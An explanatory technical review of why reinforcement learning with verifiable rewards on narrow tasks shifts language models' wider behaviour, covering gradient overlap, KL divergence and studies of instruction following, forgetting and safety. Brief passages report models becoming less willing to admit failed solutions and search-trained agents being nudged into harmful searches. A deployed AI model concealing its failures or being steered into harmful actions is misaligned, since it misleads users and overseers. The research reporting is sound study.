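# Why reinforcement learning on a narrow task changes a language model's wider behaviour: the mechanistic explanations

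## How can training on one task change a model's answers to unrelated questions?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. The longest stage of training uses text from the internet and similar sources and produces a model that continues documents. The shorter stages that follow are called post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides them into three types. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, which gives it its question-and-answer format. Tuning on human preferences mostly shapes style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks where an automatic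 check can score the result, such as mathematics and code.

RLVR often uses a narrow range of prompts, but it can also change how a model responds to very different ones. The model may follow instructions less closely, give less varied answers, or shift in tone and character. Off-domain drift is any such change, good or bad. Forgetting is drift that shows up as lower scores on tasks the model could do before. Both terms compare the model with the starting model, which is the model before the training in question. Many papers call this the base model, even when it has already been fine-tuned.

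Training a model on algebra can change how it writes a letter of complaint, because the same weights produce both the algebra and the letter. A fuller explanation requires some notation.

### Two ways of training on a task

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Its logarithm is the sum of their log probabilities.

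SFT starts from answers that a person or another model has written in advance, and it raises their probability. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which for SFT is

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the written examples.

The E stands for an average over prompts and answers. The loss depends only on the probability of the examples, and it falls as that probability rises.

In RLVR the model writes the answers itself. A program then scores each one, for example by comparing its final number with the correct one. The policy-gradient loss is

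L_RL = −E[ A(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π.

The advantage, A(x,y), is how much higher the reward for answer y is than the average reward for the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses and identifies two differences. The first is that RLVR is on-policy, so it trains on answers from the current model, while SFT uses a fixed set. The second is that RLVR makes some answers less probable, which SFT never does directly. For a single answer from the fixed set, though, an SFT step is the same as a policy-gradient step with the advantage fixed at 1.

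Much of the RLVR research relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each a reward, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Every token in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage, whether the step it belongs to is right or wrong. GRPO also has a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round,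 and often a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) leave both out of their analysis, citing earlier work in which training did as well without clipping and, with careful tuning, without the penalty.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy is one of two quantities that appear in nearly every explanation of off-domain drift. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, and equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes. If a prompt has two possible answers and the model gives each of them half the time, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.33.

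KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it has a direction. KL(starting‖trained) takes the answers of the starting model and averages log(starting probability / trained probability) over them. KL(trained‖starting) swaps the roles and averages over the trained model's answers. Let training move the two-answer model from 50/50 to 90/10:

- KL(starting‖trained) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.
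- KL(trained‖starting) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The gap between the two divergences widens when training nearly removes an answer. At 99.9/0.1, KL(starting‖trained) is 2.76 and KL(trained‖starting) is only 0.69. KL(starting‖trained) grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving one of the starting model's answers approaches zero, whereas KL(trained‖starting) can never exceed log 2 in this example. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(starting‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task.

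KL divergence can also detect a change that entropy misses. If a model's probabilities for two answers go from 60/40 to 40/60, it now prefers the other answer, but its entropy is the same. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) similarly criticises studies that track training through entropy, because entropy averages over the entire vocabulary and can miss shifts among the few tokens the model is at all likely to choose.

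### Why an update spreads

A policy-gradient step on one answer y to a prompt x adds η·A(x,y)·∇log π(y|x) to the model's weights, where η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which log π(y|x) changes as that weight increases.

Now take a different prompt x′ and some answer y′ to it. The step has changed the weights, so log π(y′|x′) changes too. For a small step, the change is each weight's movement multiplied by the sensitivity of log π(y′|x′) to that weight, summed over all the weights:

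Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x,y) · ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)

The dot product of the last two factors is the overlap between the two gradients. If the same weight changes make both answers more likely, the overlap is positive and the two probabilities rise and fall together. If the overlap is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely, and if it is zero, the probability of y′ doesn't change, to a first approximation. The subject matter of x and x′ affects the result only through the gradients.

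*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the SFT version of this calculation for language models, along with versions for preference tuning. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends it to GRPO, where the overlap becomes a sum over pairs of tokens. Ren splits the influence into three factors: how far the prediction on the training example is from its target, how similar the two examples are as measured by the network's gradients, and how the probabilities on the second example renormalise so that they still sum to one. The derivation neglects terms of order η², which Ren acknowledges can matter over a long run, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Practical optimisers carry momentum from earlier steps and rescale the step separately for each weight, so with them the overlap of raw gradients only approximates the first-order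 change.

The formula is symmetric, so if a step on a maths answer raises some chat answer, a step of the same size on that chat answer would raise the maths answer by the same amount. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, proves a symmetry theorem for these one-step dynamics. The symmetry doesn't protect the chat answer in practice, because a batch of maths problems contains no chat prompt whose reward could push that answer back.

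A toy model shows the size of the effect. In it, a language model has a habit, such as opening its replies with a promise to double-check everything. The habit's strength is its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the habit appears. The log-odds equal a shared weight plus a maths-only weight on maths prompts, and the same shared weight plus a chat-only weight on chat prompts. The habit starts with a probability of 10% on both kinds of prompt, or log-odds of −2.20.

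Training on maths raises the shared weight and the maths-only weight by 0.5 each and leaves the chat-only weight unchanged. On maths prompts, the log-odds of the habit rise by 1, which takes its probability from 10% to about 23%. On chat prompts, the log-odds rise by 0.5, which takes the probability from 10% to about 15.5%, even though training included no chat prompts. The gradient of the maths log-odds with respect to the three weights is (1, 1, 0), and the gradient of the chat log-odds is (1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1, while the dot product of the maths gradient with itself is 2, so the chat log-odds rise half as much as the maths log-odds.

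The same shift in log-odds can be easy or hard to detect, depending on how common the behaviour was before training. A rise of 0.5 takes a behaviour from 50% to 62%, but from 1% to only 1.6%. A test on a few hundred chat prompts would probably detect the first change and miss the second.

The toy model assumes that maths training strengthens the habit, but a checker that looks only at the final number does not directly reward opening sentences. GRPO can still strengthen the habit, as the earlier group of eight answers with two correct shows. If all eight open with the same promise, the advantages on those opening words add up to zero and the update leaves them alone. Ren makes this point about tokens that correct and incorrect answers share. If the promise opens both correct answers and only two of the six wrong ones, the advantages add up to about +2.3 and the habit grows, even if the promise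 did not help produce the correct answers. With groups this small, a chance association between a phrase and a correct answer is enough to strengthen the phrase, and the update also affects every prompt whose gradient overlaps.

### What researchers have measured

Ren's simplest demonstration uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. One deliberately large update on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but barely changed it for an image of a 0. The ranking of which digits influence which stayed fairly stable through most of training. If it had kept changing, one-step overlaps would predict little about a long run. The spillover pushed the network towards mislabelling 9s as 4s, but it faded near the end of training as the network learned to tell the two apart.

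The direct evidence for language models begins with SFT. Ren fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5,000 examples from two sets of conversational data, and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. Paraphrases of the trained answer became more likely at first, then less likely as training continued. Ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. Ren's interpretation is that the overlap pushes up the probability of similar answers, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one pushes down the probability of every answer except the trained one. Once the model has learned the example, the upward effect weakens and the downward effect outweighs it.

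In that experiment, Ren also paired questions with answers that belonged to other questions in the training set, and measured the probability the model gave to these mismatched answers. It kept rising throughout training, so learning an answer to question B also made that answer more likely as a reply to question A. Ren and Sutherland propose this as a cause of one type of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase or fact from a context where it was right, but they call the explanation hypothetical. The evidence for the spillover is stronger than the evidence for its link to hallucination. Both questions were in the training set, however, so the result doesn't yet show spillover to untrained prompts.

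Penalising one answer can also change the probabilities of others. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 70%, 25% and 5%, and an update penalises the third. One gradient step of moderate size on the model's raw scores changes these to roughly 81%, 18% and 1%. The second answer becomes less likely although nothing penalised it, and the most likely answer gains probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They found it in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and where long runs can make even the preferred answers less likely. The effect is worst when the penalised answer was already improbable. Penalising the 70% answer with a step of the same size gives about 58%, 36% and 6%, a more even spread than before. On-policy training mostly penalises answers that the model does give, so Ren expects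 it to squeeze less than DPO on a fixed data set. DPO results are therefore a poor guide to the squeezing effect in RLVR.

Deng and colleagues studied the question in GRPO itself. They had small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) write eight answers to each of a set of competition-style maths problems, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, measured how the log-probability of its correct answers had changed, and then reset the model. For many problems the log-probability barely rose, and for a good share of those given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell, although one would expect it to rise every time. When the researchers removed the negative advantages and trained on the correct answers alone, it rose much more on most problems, in many cases several times as much.

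Deng and colleagues attribute the correct answers' smaller gains to their overlap with wrong answers. In one example, the problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gives eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of this answer, including the steps it shares with correct answers. To test whether this matters, the researchers estimated each token's overlap and weakened the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that overlapped most with correct ones. The correct answers recovered much of their lost gain. Weakening the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, which is the best evidence in the study that overlap contributes to the loss.

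The effect on test scores is less certain. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, the average over five benchmarks was 41.1 with ordinary GRPO, 41.9 with the weakened penalties and 39.8 with correct answers only. One problem on AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, accounts for most of the gain from weakening the penalties and about half of the drop from using correct answers only. So although negative advantages hold down the probability of correct answers in a single step, removing them would not necessarily improve training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a later paper on models that use search tools, derives that the harm grows when the model gives the wrong answers low probability or when their internal representations closely resemble those of correct answers.

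These studies establish the mechanism mainly within a single prompt. The GRPO measurements compare answers to the same problem, and Ren's probes mostly use the prompt that supplied the training example. Nobody in this line of work has tracked the overlap between a maths answer and a reply to someone asking for advice through a full RLVR run. (The closest measurement, of the first gradient step in training on insecure code, is covered with the evidence on trait directions.) One reason is the amount of computation required. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula from one prompt to another, but only to the first token of the reply, to keep the calculation manageable. Another difficulty is that the effects of single updates do not reveal how a policy evolves over a whole run, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* objects. The gradients,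 and therefore their overlaps, change as the weights do.

### Four questions to keep apart

In a network where most prompts share most weights, the overlap will rarely be exactly zero, so the overlap formula leads us to expect some off-domain drift. It doesn't predict how much drift a given run will produce, or what kind. The proposed explanations address different parts of that problem.

Training can change a model in several ways, which have to be checked separately. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's, but only on the prompts tested, so it can be small on maths prompts and larger on chat. The location of the changed weights also matters, because an update to a few weights could still affect every prompt if all prompts share those weights, like the first weight in the toy example. Entropy measures how varied the answers are, and a model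 can settle on a single phrasing for each answer while its accuracy and manners stay the same. Traits need their own check, because two models at the same distance from their starting point, with equally varied answers, may still differ if one has become more formal and the other more reckless.

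## What has been seen to change outside the trained task?

A study can show that RLVR changed a behaviour only if it tests the same model before and after RLVR, with no other training in between and with the same prompts and scoring both times. Many published studies instead compare a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model. These models usually also differ by an SFT stage, and the reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

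### Instruction following

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, consists of 420 maths problems, each with one to three constraints, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing sentence. A program checks the constraints. An answer must meet all of them to pass, but its maths need not be right.

The researchers took four Qwen2.5 models with no instruction tuning and trained copies of each on maths. They trained some copies with GRPO alone, some with SFT on 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and some with SFT followed by GRPO. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B passed on 67 of the 420 problems. It passed on 44 after GRPO alone, 33 after SFT alone, and 32 after both. The other three models passed on two, four and eight fewer problems after GRPO alone. All four scores fell, but only the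 drop in Qwen2.5-7B is larger than chance would readily produce with 420 problems. None of the models did well on the task before training, so their scores had little room to fall.

MathIF also tests models on maths problems, the kind of prompt RLVR trained them on, so a lower score there is only partly off-domain drift. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more ordinary requests and found no loss from RLVR. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, once with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and twice with SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B, first with that model's long "thinking" text and then without it. On IFEval, about 540 general requests with constraints a program can check, the starting model met 69.2% of the constraints, the GRPO model 70.0%, and the two SFT models 42.3% and 41.4%.

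Both studies found that SFT on another model's solutions harms instruction following. They disagree about RLVR's effect, perhaps because one tested on maths prompts and the other on general ones. They also used different models, so we can't tell from comparing them why they disagree.

### Other abilities

Huan and colleagues also tested whether maths training helps elsewhere. After GRPO, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.6 to 57.7, and the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 29.7 to 40.6. SFT with thinking text raised GPQA almost as much, to 55.9, but lowered LiveCodeBench to 21.9. Across four reasoning benchmarks outside maths, the average went from 30.2 to 51.0 with GRPO and to 45.3 with this version of SFT. (The published GRPO average is 60.0, which doesn't match the four scores behind it.)

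About two-thirds of the GRPO gain comes from one benchmark, ACPBench, which has multiple-choice questions about planning. The starting model scored 10.7%, below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, so it was probably not giving its answers in the form the scorer expected. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70%, and learning to state an answer clearly could account for much of that rise.

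The same problem affects the apparent losses from SFT. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains made-up content. The SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, against 35.7% for the starting model and 40.7% for the GRPO model. Random guessing would score about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the scorer couldn't parse the answers as yes or no. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model for a resignation email, it filled its response with words like "Hmm" and "Wait", a pattern learned from the reasoning examples.

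The researchers also surveyed existing reasoning models using a transferability index, which is a model's average relative gain on a group of other tasks divided by its average relative gain on maths, multiplied by 100. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. However, all six RL models started from pretrained models with no instruction tuning, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more general ability to lose. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because all its runs started from the same model, but its SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the GRPO run, which may explain part of the difference.

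### Refusing harmful requests

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested open models before and after RLVR on 1,418 harmful requests from five data sets. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Averaged over all model pairs, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. For two models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT, the share was about 25 points higher than for the starting model. The SFT models learned from different data, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

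The average for RLVR also hides differences between models. Some of the largest improvements came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose safety behaviour was already weak. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five data sets, it gave harmful responses to 62.6% of requests before RLVR, 52.6% after one RLVR run and 38.0% after another that used a different algorithm. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had been trained for safety, got worse on BeaverTails, rising from 9.9% to 15.7%. The standard error is about one point on each figure, so that rise is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests. The same model barely changed on the other four data sets. RLVR therefore did some damage to safety, but far less than SFT did in the two SFT models.

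Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR preserves safety under certain conditions. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the model chooses a line of response r, which succeeds at the task with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). RLVR with a KL penalty of strength β has a known optimum, in which each r keeps its starting probability multiplied by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The average safety then changes by

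Δ safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are both taken under the starting model. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This proof's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. Responses to a harmful request earn no maths reward, so w is constant and the formula predicts no change. The formula leaves out the overlap between gradients on different prompts and can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct became more harmful on BeaverTails.

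Other evidence suggests that reasoning training can weaken safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models without additional safety training were less safe than the models they were trained from. Reasoning models can be trained with SFT, RL or both, so this pattern alone doesn't show that RL is the cause. Models trained by RL to use search tools still refuse most harmful requests, but *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that a small prompt to search first can make them run a series of harmful searches.

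### Admitting ignorance and failure

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "RLVR tax", a set of side effects. Models attempt questions they used to leave unanswered, become overconfident, follow instructions less well and expose more private or unsafe material in their longer reasoning. Tu and colleagues add that these effects are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, and their data on unanswered questions support this.

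Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 of a set of factual questions unanswered. A model of the same size trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left only 102 unanswered, and an RL-trained reasoning model left 103. So at this size, SFT alone is enough to produce the whole drop. On the questions they all attempted, the models' accuracy was 12.5%, 10.5% and 10.0%, respectively. The number of unanswered questions also fell from 480 for DeepSeek-V3 to 81 for R1, but R1's training included SFT as well as RL. These counts also depend on format, because the scorer marks a question as unanswered whenever it finds no answer to extract.

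Whether a model admits that its solution failed is closer to a question of character. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They first used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its failures, then ran GRPO with a reward for correct solutions only. Over 20 runs, the average rate of admitting failure fell from 67.7% to 62.8%, a change that could be due to chance given how much the runs differed. Individual runs ended between 25.7% and 90.3%, with ten above the starting rate and ten below. The share of puzzles solved varied much less, from 34% to 49%.

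The spread also appeared when a prompt asking the model to report failures replaced the SFT stage. In eight such runs from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the rate ended anywhere from 5.6% to 62.8%. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread, so it may depend on the model family. These tests used the trained task, so they don't measure off-domain drift. But from one run a researcher could have concluded that RLVR makes models hide their mistakes, and from another run of the same recipe that it makes them more candid. The studies of instruction following and safety mostly report one run per setting, so their smaller differences deserve little weight.

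### Simpler explanations

Long reasoning can reduce instruction following without any further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step. With reasoning, the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and all but one of the models did worse. The models tended to add explanations that broke a constraint, or to plan the content carefully but overlook a word limit. Their attention (the weight the network gives to earlier tokens) also shifted away from the constraints. A reasoning model could therefore score lower simply because it reasons at length, even if training has not made it worse at following instructions when it answers directly.

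Fu and colleagues tested the effect of response length by using RL to further train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They gave no reward to responses that ran over a set limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of individual constraints that the model met rose from 36.6% to 39.9%. With limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the share was 36.8%, 35.9% and 34.1%, so the model followed instructions less well than before only at the two longest limits. Maths accuracy was 28.7% with the shortest limit and 39.8% with the longest.

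If distance from the instruction is the cause, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning should help. It did for Qwen3-32B, whose pass rate on MathIF rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its share of correct maths answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by RL directly from a pretrained model, the share of constraints met barely changed, from 32.3% to 33.1%, and the share of correct maths answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Distance may therefore matter less in models trained by RL alone. Neither the length limits nor the repetition test used Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest drop under GRPO. Separating the effects of training and length would require comparing that model before and after RLVR, either with reasoning turned off or at matched response lengths.

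Output format may also explain part of the decline in instruction-following. Fu and colleagues tried adding a small bonus to their GRPO training for including the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B passed 67 of the 420 MathIF problems before training, 44 after training without the bonus, and 61 after training with it. The bonus recovered most of the loss even though it did not reward following the constraints. A clear boundary may stop stray reasoning from spoiling the answer. But the two maths-specialised models did not benefit, and the bonus lowered Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy somewhat.

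Scoring choices can affect results even more than training does. Li and colleagues reported an IFEval score of 30.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.2% for the same model, apparently on the same measure (the share of constraints met, forgiving minor formatting slips). Peng and colleagues removed the reasoning text before scoring, while Li and colleagues made the model choose its most likely token at every step. Either choice could explain part of the gap. The two studies also differ by 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Scores from different papers are therefore of little use for measuring a change of five or ten points.

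An earlier SFT stage is easier to rule out as a cause, because the GRPO-only runs of Fu and colleagues, the GRPO run of Huan and colleagues, and the RLVR pairs of Cho and colleagues all apply RL directly to the starting model. DeepSeek-R1 was not trained from V3 in this way, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not fully controlled. In their tests, R1 scored only 1.9 points below V3 on IFEval.

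Contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, mainly casts doubt on claims of improvement. RLVR could make a model better at recalling answers it had already memorised, which would look like transfer. The experiment by Huan and colleagues can't rule this out for GPQA. LiveCodeBench guards against it by adding new problems, but the study used an early version. Contamination is a poor explanation for a drop on IFEval or MathIF, where a program checks the constraints and there is no answer key to memorise.

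Prompt templates and the number of samples per question can also shift scores. Tu and colleagues re-ran published reasoning models under standard settings, and their results on AIME 2024 differed from the reported scores by 7.9 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.1 for Polaris-7B. Testing a model with the same template and number of samples before and after training removes most of this problem. Cho and colleagues used the same template throughout, a bare prompt ending in "Let's think step by step". But instruction-tuned models might refuse more often under their usual chat template, so the absolute rates of harmful responses in the study may not carry over to normal use.

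### Adding instruction checks to the reward

Peng and colleagues rewarded instruction following directly. They built a set of 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each. Code checked length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B judged constraints that need interpretation, such as style. The reward was the average of the two scores. After GRPO training on this data, the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met rose from 59.9% to 75.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 68.4% to 84.5% for TULU 3 SFT, a general chat model. Both models also improved on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. On the harder Omni-MATH, the DeepSeek model fell from 35.0% to 33.6% and the TULU model rose from 11.4% to 12.4%.

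The gains extended to multi-turn and multilingual conversations, although the training data were single requests in English. Unfamiliar kinds of constraints may be harder. Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, a test with 58 constraints outside the usual training sets. Models that had overfitted to familiar constraints struggled on it, though RLVR improved the results there too.

This training used only instruction data, and neither model had been through RLVR on maths. The results therefore show that RLVR can teach instruction following, but not that instruction checks would prevent or undo a loss caused by maths training. A direct test would run maths RLVR twice from the same starting model, once with instruction checks in the reward and once without.

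| Change | Size | Did RL alone cause it? | How secure is it? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer constraints followed on maths problems | Pass rate from 16.0% to 10.5% in Qwen2.5-7B; falls of 0.5 to 1.9 points in three other models | Yes, but longer reasoning or output format may be the route | Moderate for Qwen2.5-7B, weak for the others | Fu and colleagues |
| Little change in following general instructions | 69.2% to 70.0% after RL; about 42% after SFT | RL alone caused no drop | Fairly secure for this model, from one run | Huan and colleagues |
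| Higher scores on reasoning tasks outside maths | Average from 30.2 to 51.0 | Yes | Direction fairly secure; size inflated by answer format | Huan and colleagues |
| Mixed changes in harmful responses | Average fall of 3.2 points; rise from 9.9% to 15.7% in one instruction-tuned model on one data set | Yes | Absence of a large loss fairly secure; the rise needs repeat runs | Cho and colleagues |
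| Fewer questions left unanswered | 1,136 to 102 after SFT, and 103 in an RL model | No, SFT is enough | Large drop, but partly dependent on answer format | Tu and colleagues |
| Unpredictable admission of failure on the trained task | Average from 67.7% to 62.8%; single runs from 25.7% to 90.3% | Yes | Spread secure in Qwen2.5 models; average change within chance | Feng and colleagues |
| Better instruction following when the reward checks it | IFEval up by about 16 points in two models | Yes | Secure as a gain; untested as a remedy for maths RLVR | Peng and colleagues |

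## Why does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Huan and colleagues found that training on maths with SFT damaged instruction following while GRPO left it intact, but they used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT. A model whose weights have barely changed is likely to forget little, so a fair test has to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison the basis of *RL's Razor*.

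### Comparing models at equal skill

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To get the SFT answers for maths, the researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct final answer. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o.

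Forgetting meant lower scores on six benchmarks that were unrelated to the new tasks and covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. For the robot, it meant getting worse at opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's new-task score against its old-task score. A single pair of runs would show little, because a higher learning rate or a second pass over the data can improve new skills while weakening old ones. They then compared the frontiers of the two methods. A model is on the frontier if no other run of the same method beats it on one score without doing worse on the other. The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL, so this comparison avoids the gap in learning rates that weakens Huan and colleagues' comparison.

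As the new-task score rose, old-task scores stayed nearly flat along the RL frontier but fell along the SFT frontier. The fall was steepest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old skills at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as that accuracy approached its highest values. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models started from higher scores.

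Benchmark scores can also fall because a model has picked up a new answer format. To test for other changes, the researchers gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether paragraphs with similar internal representations before training still had similar ones afterwards. On a scale where 1 means no change, an RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format, though a change in representations doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost a skill.

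### A rule for predicting forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This takes hundreds of training runs, too many for a language model, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Many different distributions over answers therefore reach perfect accuracy, much as a maths problem has many correct write-ups.

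The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, from 500 images of each. The digit labels at this stage were picked at random from those of the right parity, which taught the network to spread its answers across them. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A second labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity.

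The researchers trained each method at 15 learning rates and took checkpoints during training, which gave about 500 points per method. They plotted forgetting on clothing against KL(starting‖trained) on digits, and the points from RL and both SFT versions fell along one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the same kind of fit explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The rule is convenient because it needs no data from the old tasks, which are too numerous to list for a language model.

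Shenfeld and colleagues put other candidates through the same test in the toy task:

| Quantity compared before and after training | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(starting‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖starting) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between the answer distributions | 0.56 |
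| Weight change, counting weights that matter for the old task more heavily | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the largest stretch it applies to any input) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Changes in the output distribution predicted forgetting much better than changes in the weights did. Some networks moved far in weight space without forgetting, and others forgot after small movements. (The researchers also rejected sparse updates as an explanation, because the sparsity came from numerical rounding in their runs.)

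The R² of 0.96 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run and many of the points are checkpoints from the same run. Almost any measure of how far the model has moved would therefore correlate with forgetting to some degree. The stronger evidence is that three training methods with different labels and losses fall on the same curve. The R² values for the two KL directions, 0.96 and 0.93, are also too close for the toy task to show that forgetting depends on one direction and not the other.

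### Which difference between the methods matters

If distance from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the model close. In ParityMNIST, the researchers could calculate the ideal labels by taking the starting network's probabilities for each image, removing the answers of the wrong parity and rescaling the rest. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution retained more about clothing than RL did. The researchers also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and the two performed equally well on both tasks, to within noise. SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its labels are well chosen, at least in a network this small.

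To find out whether on-policy answers or penalties for wrong ones give RL its advantage, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on chemistry with GRPO, SFT and two methods that each share only one of these features with GRPO:

- 1–0 REINFORCE samples from the current model, but gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it never penalises anything.
- SimPO uses fixed pairs and trains the model to prefer the correct answer over a wrong one.

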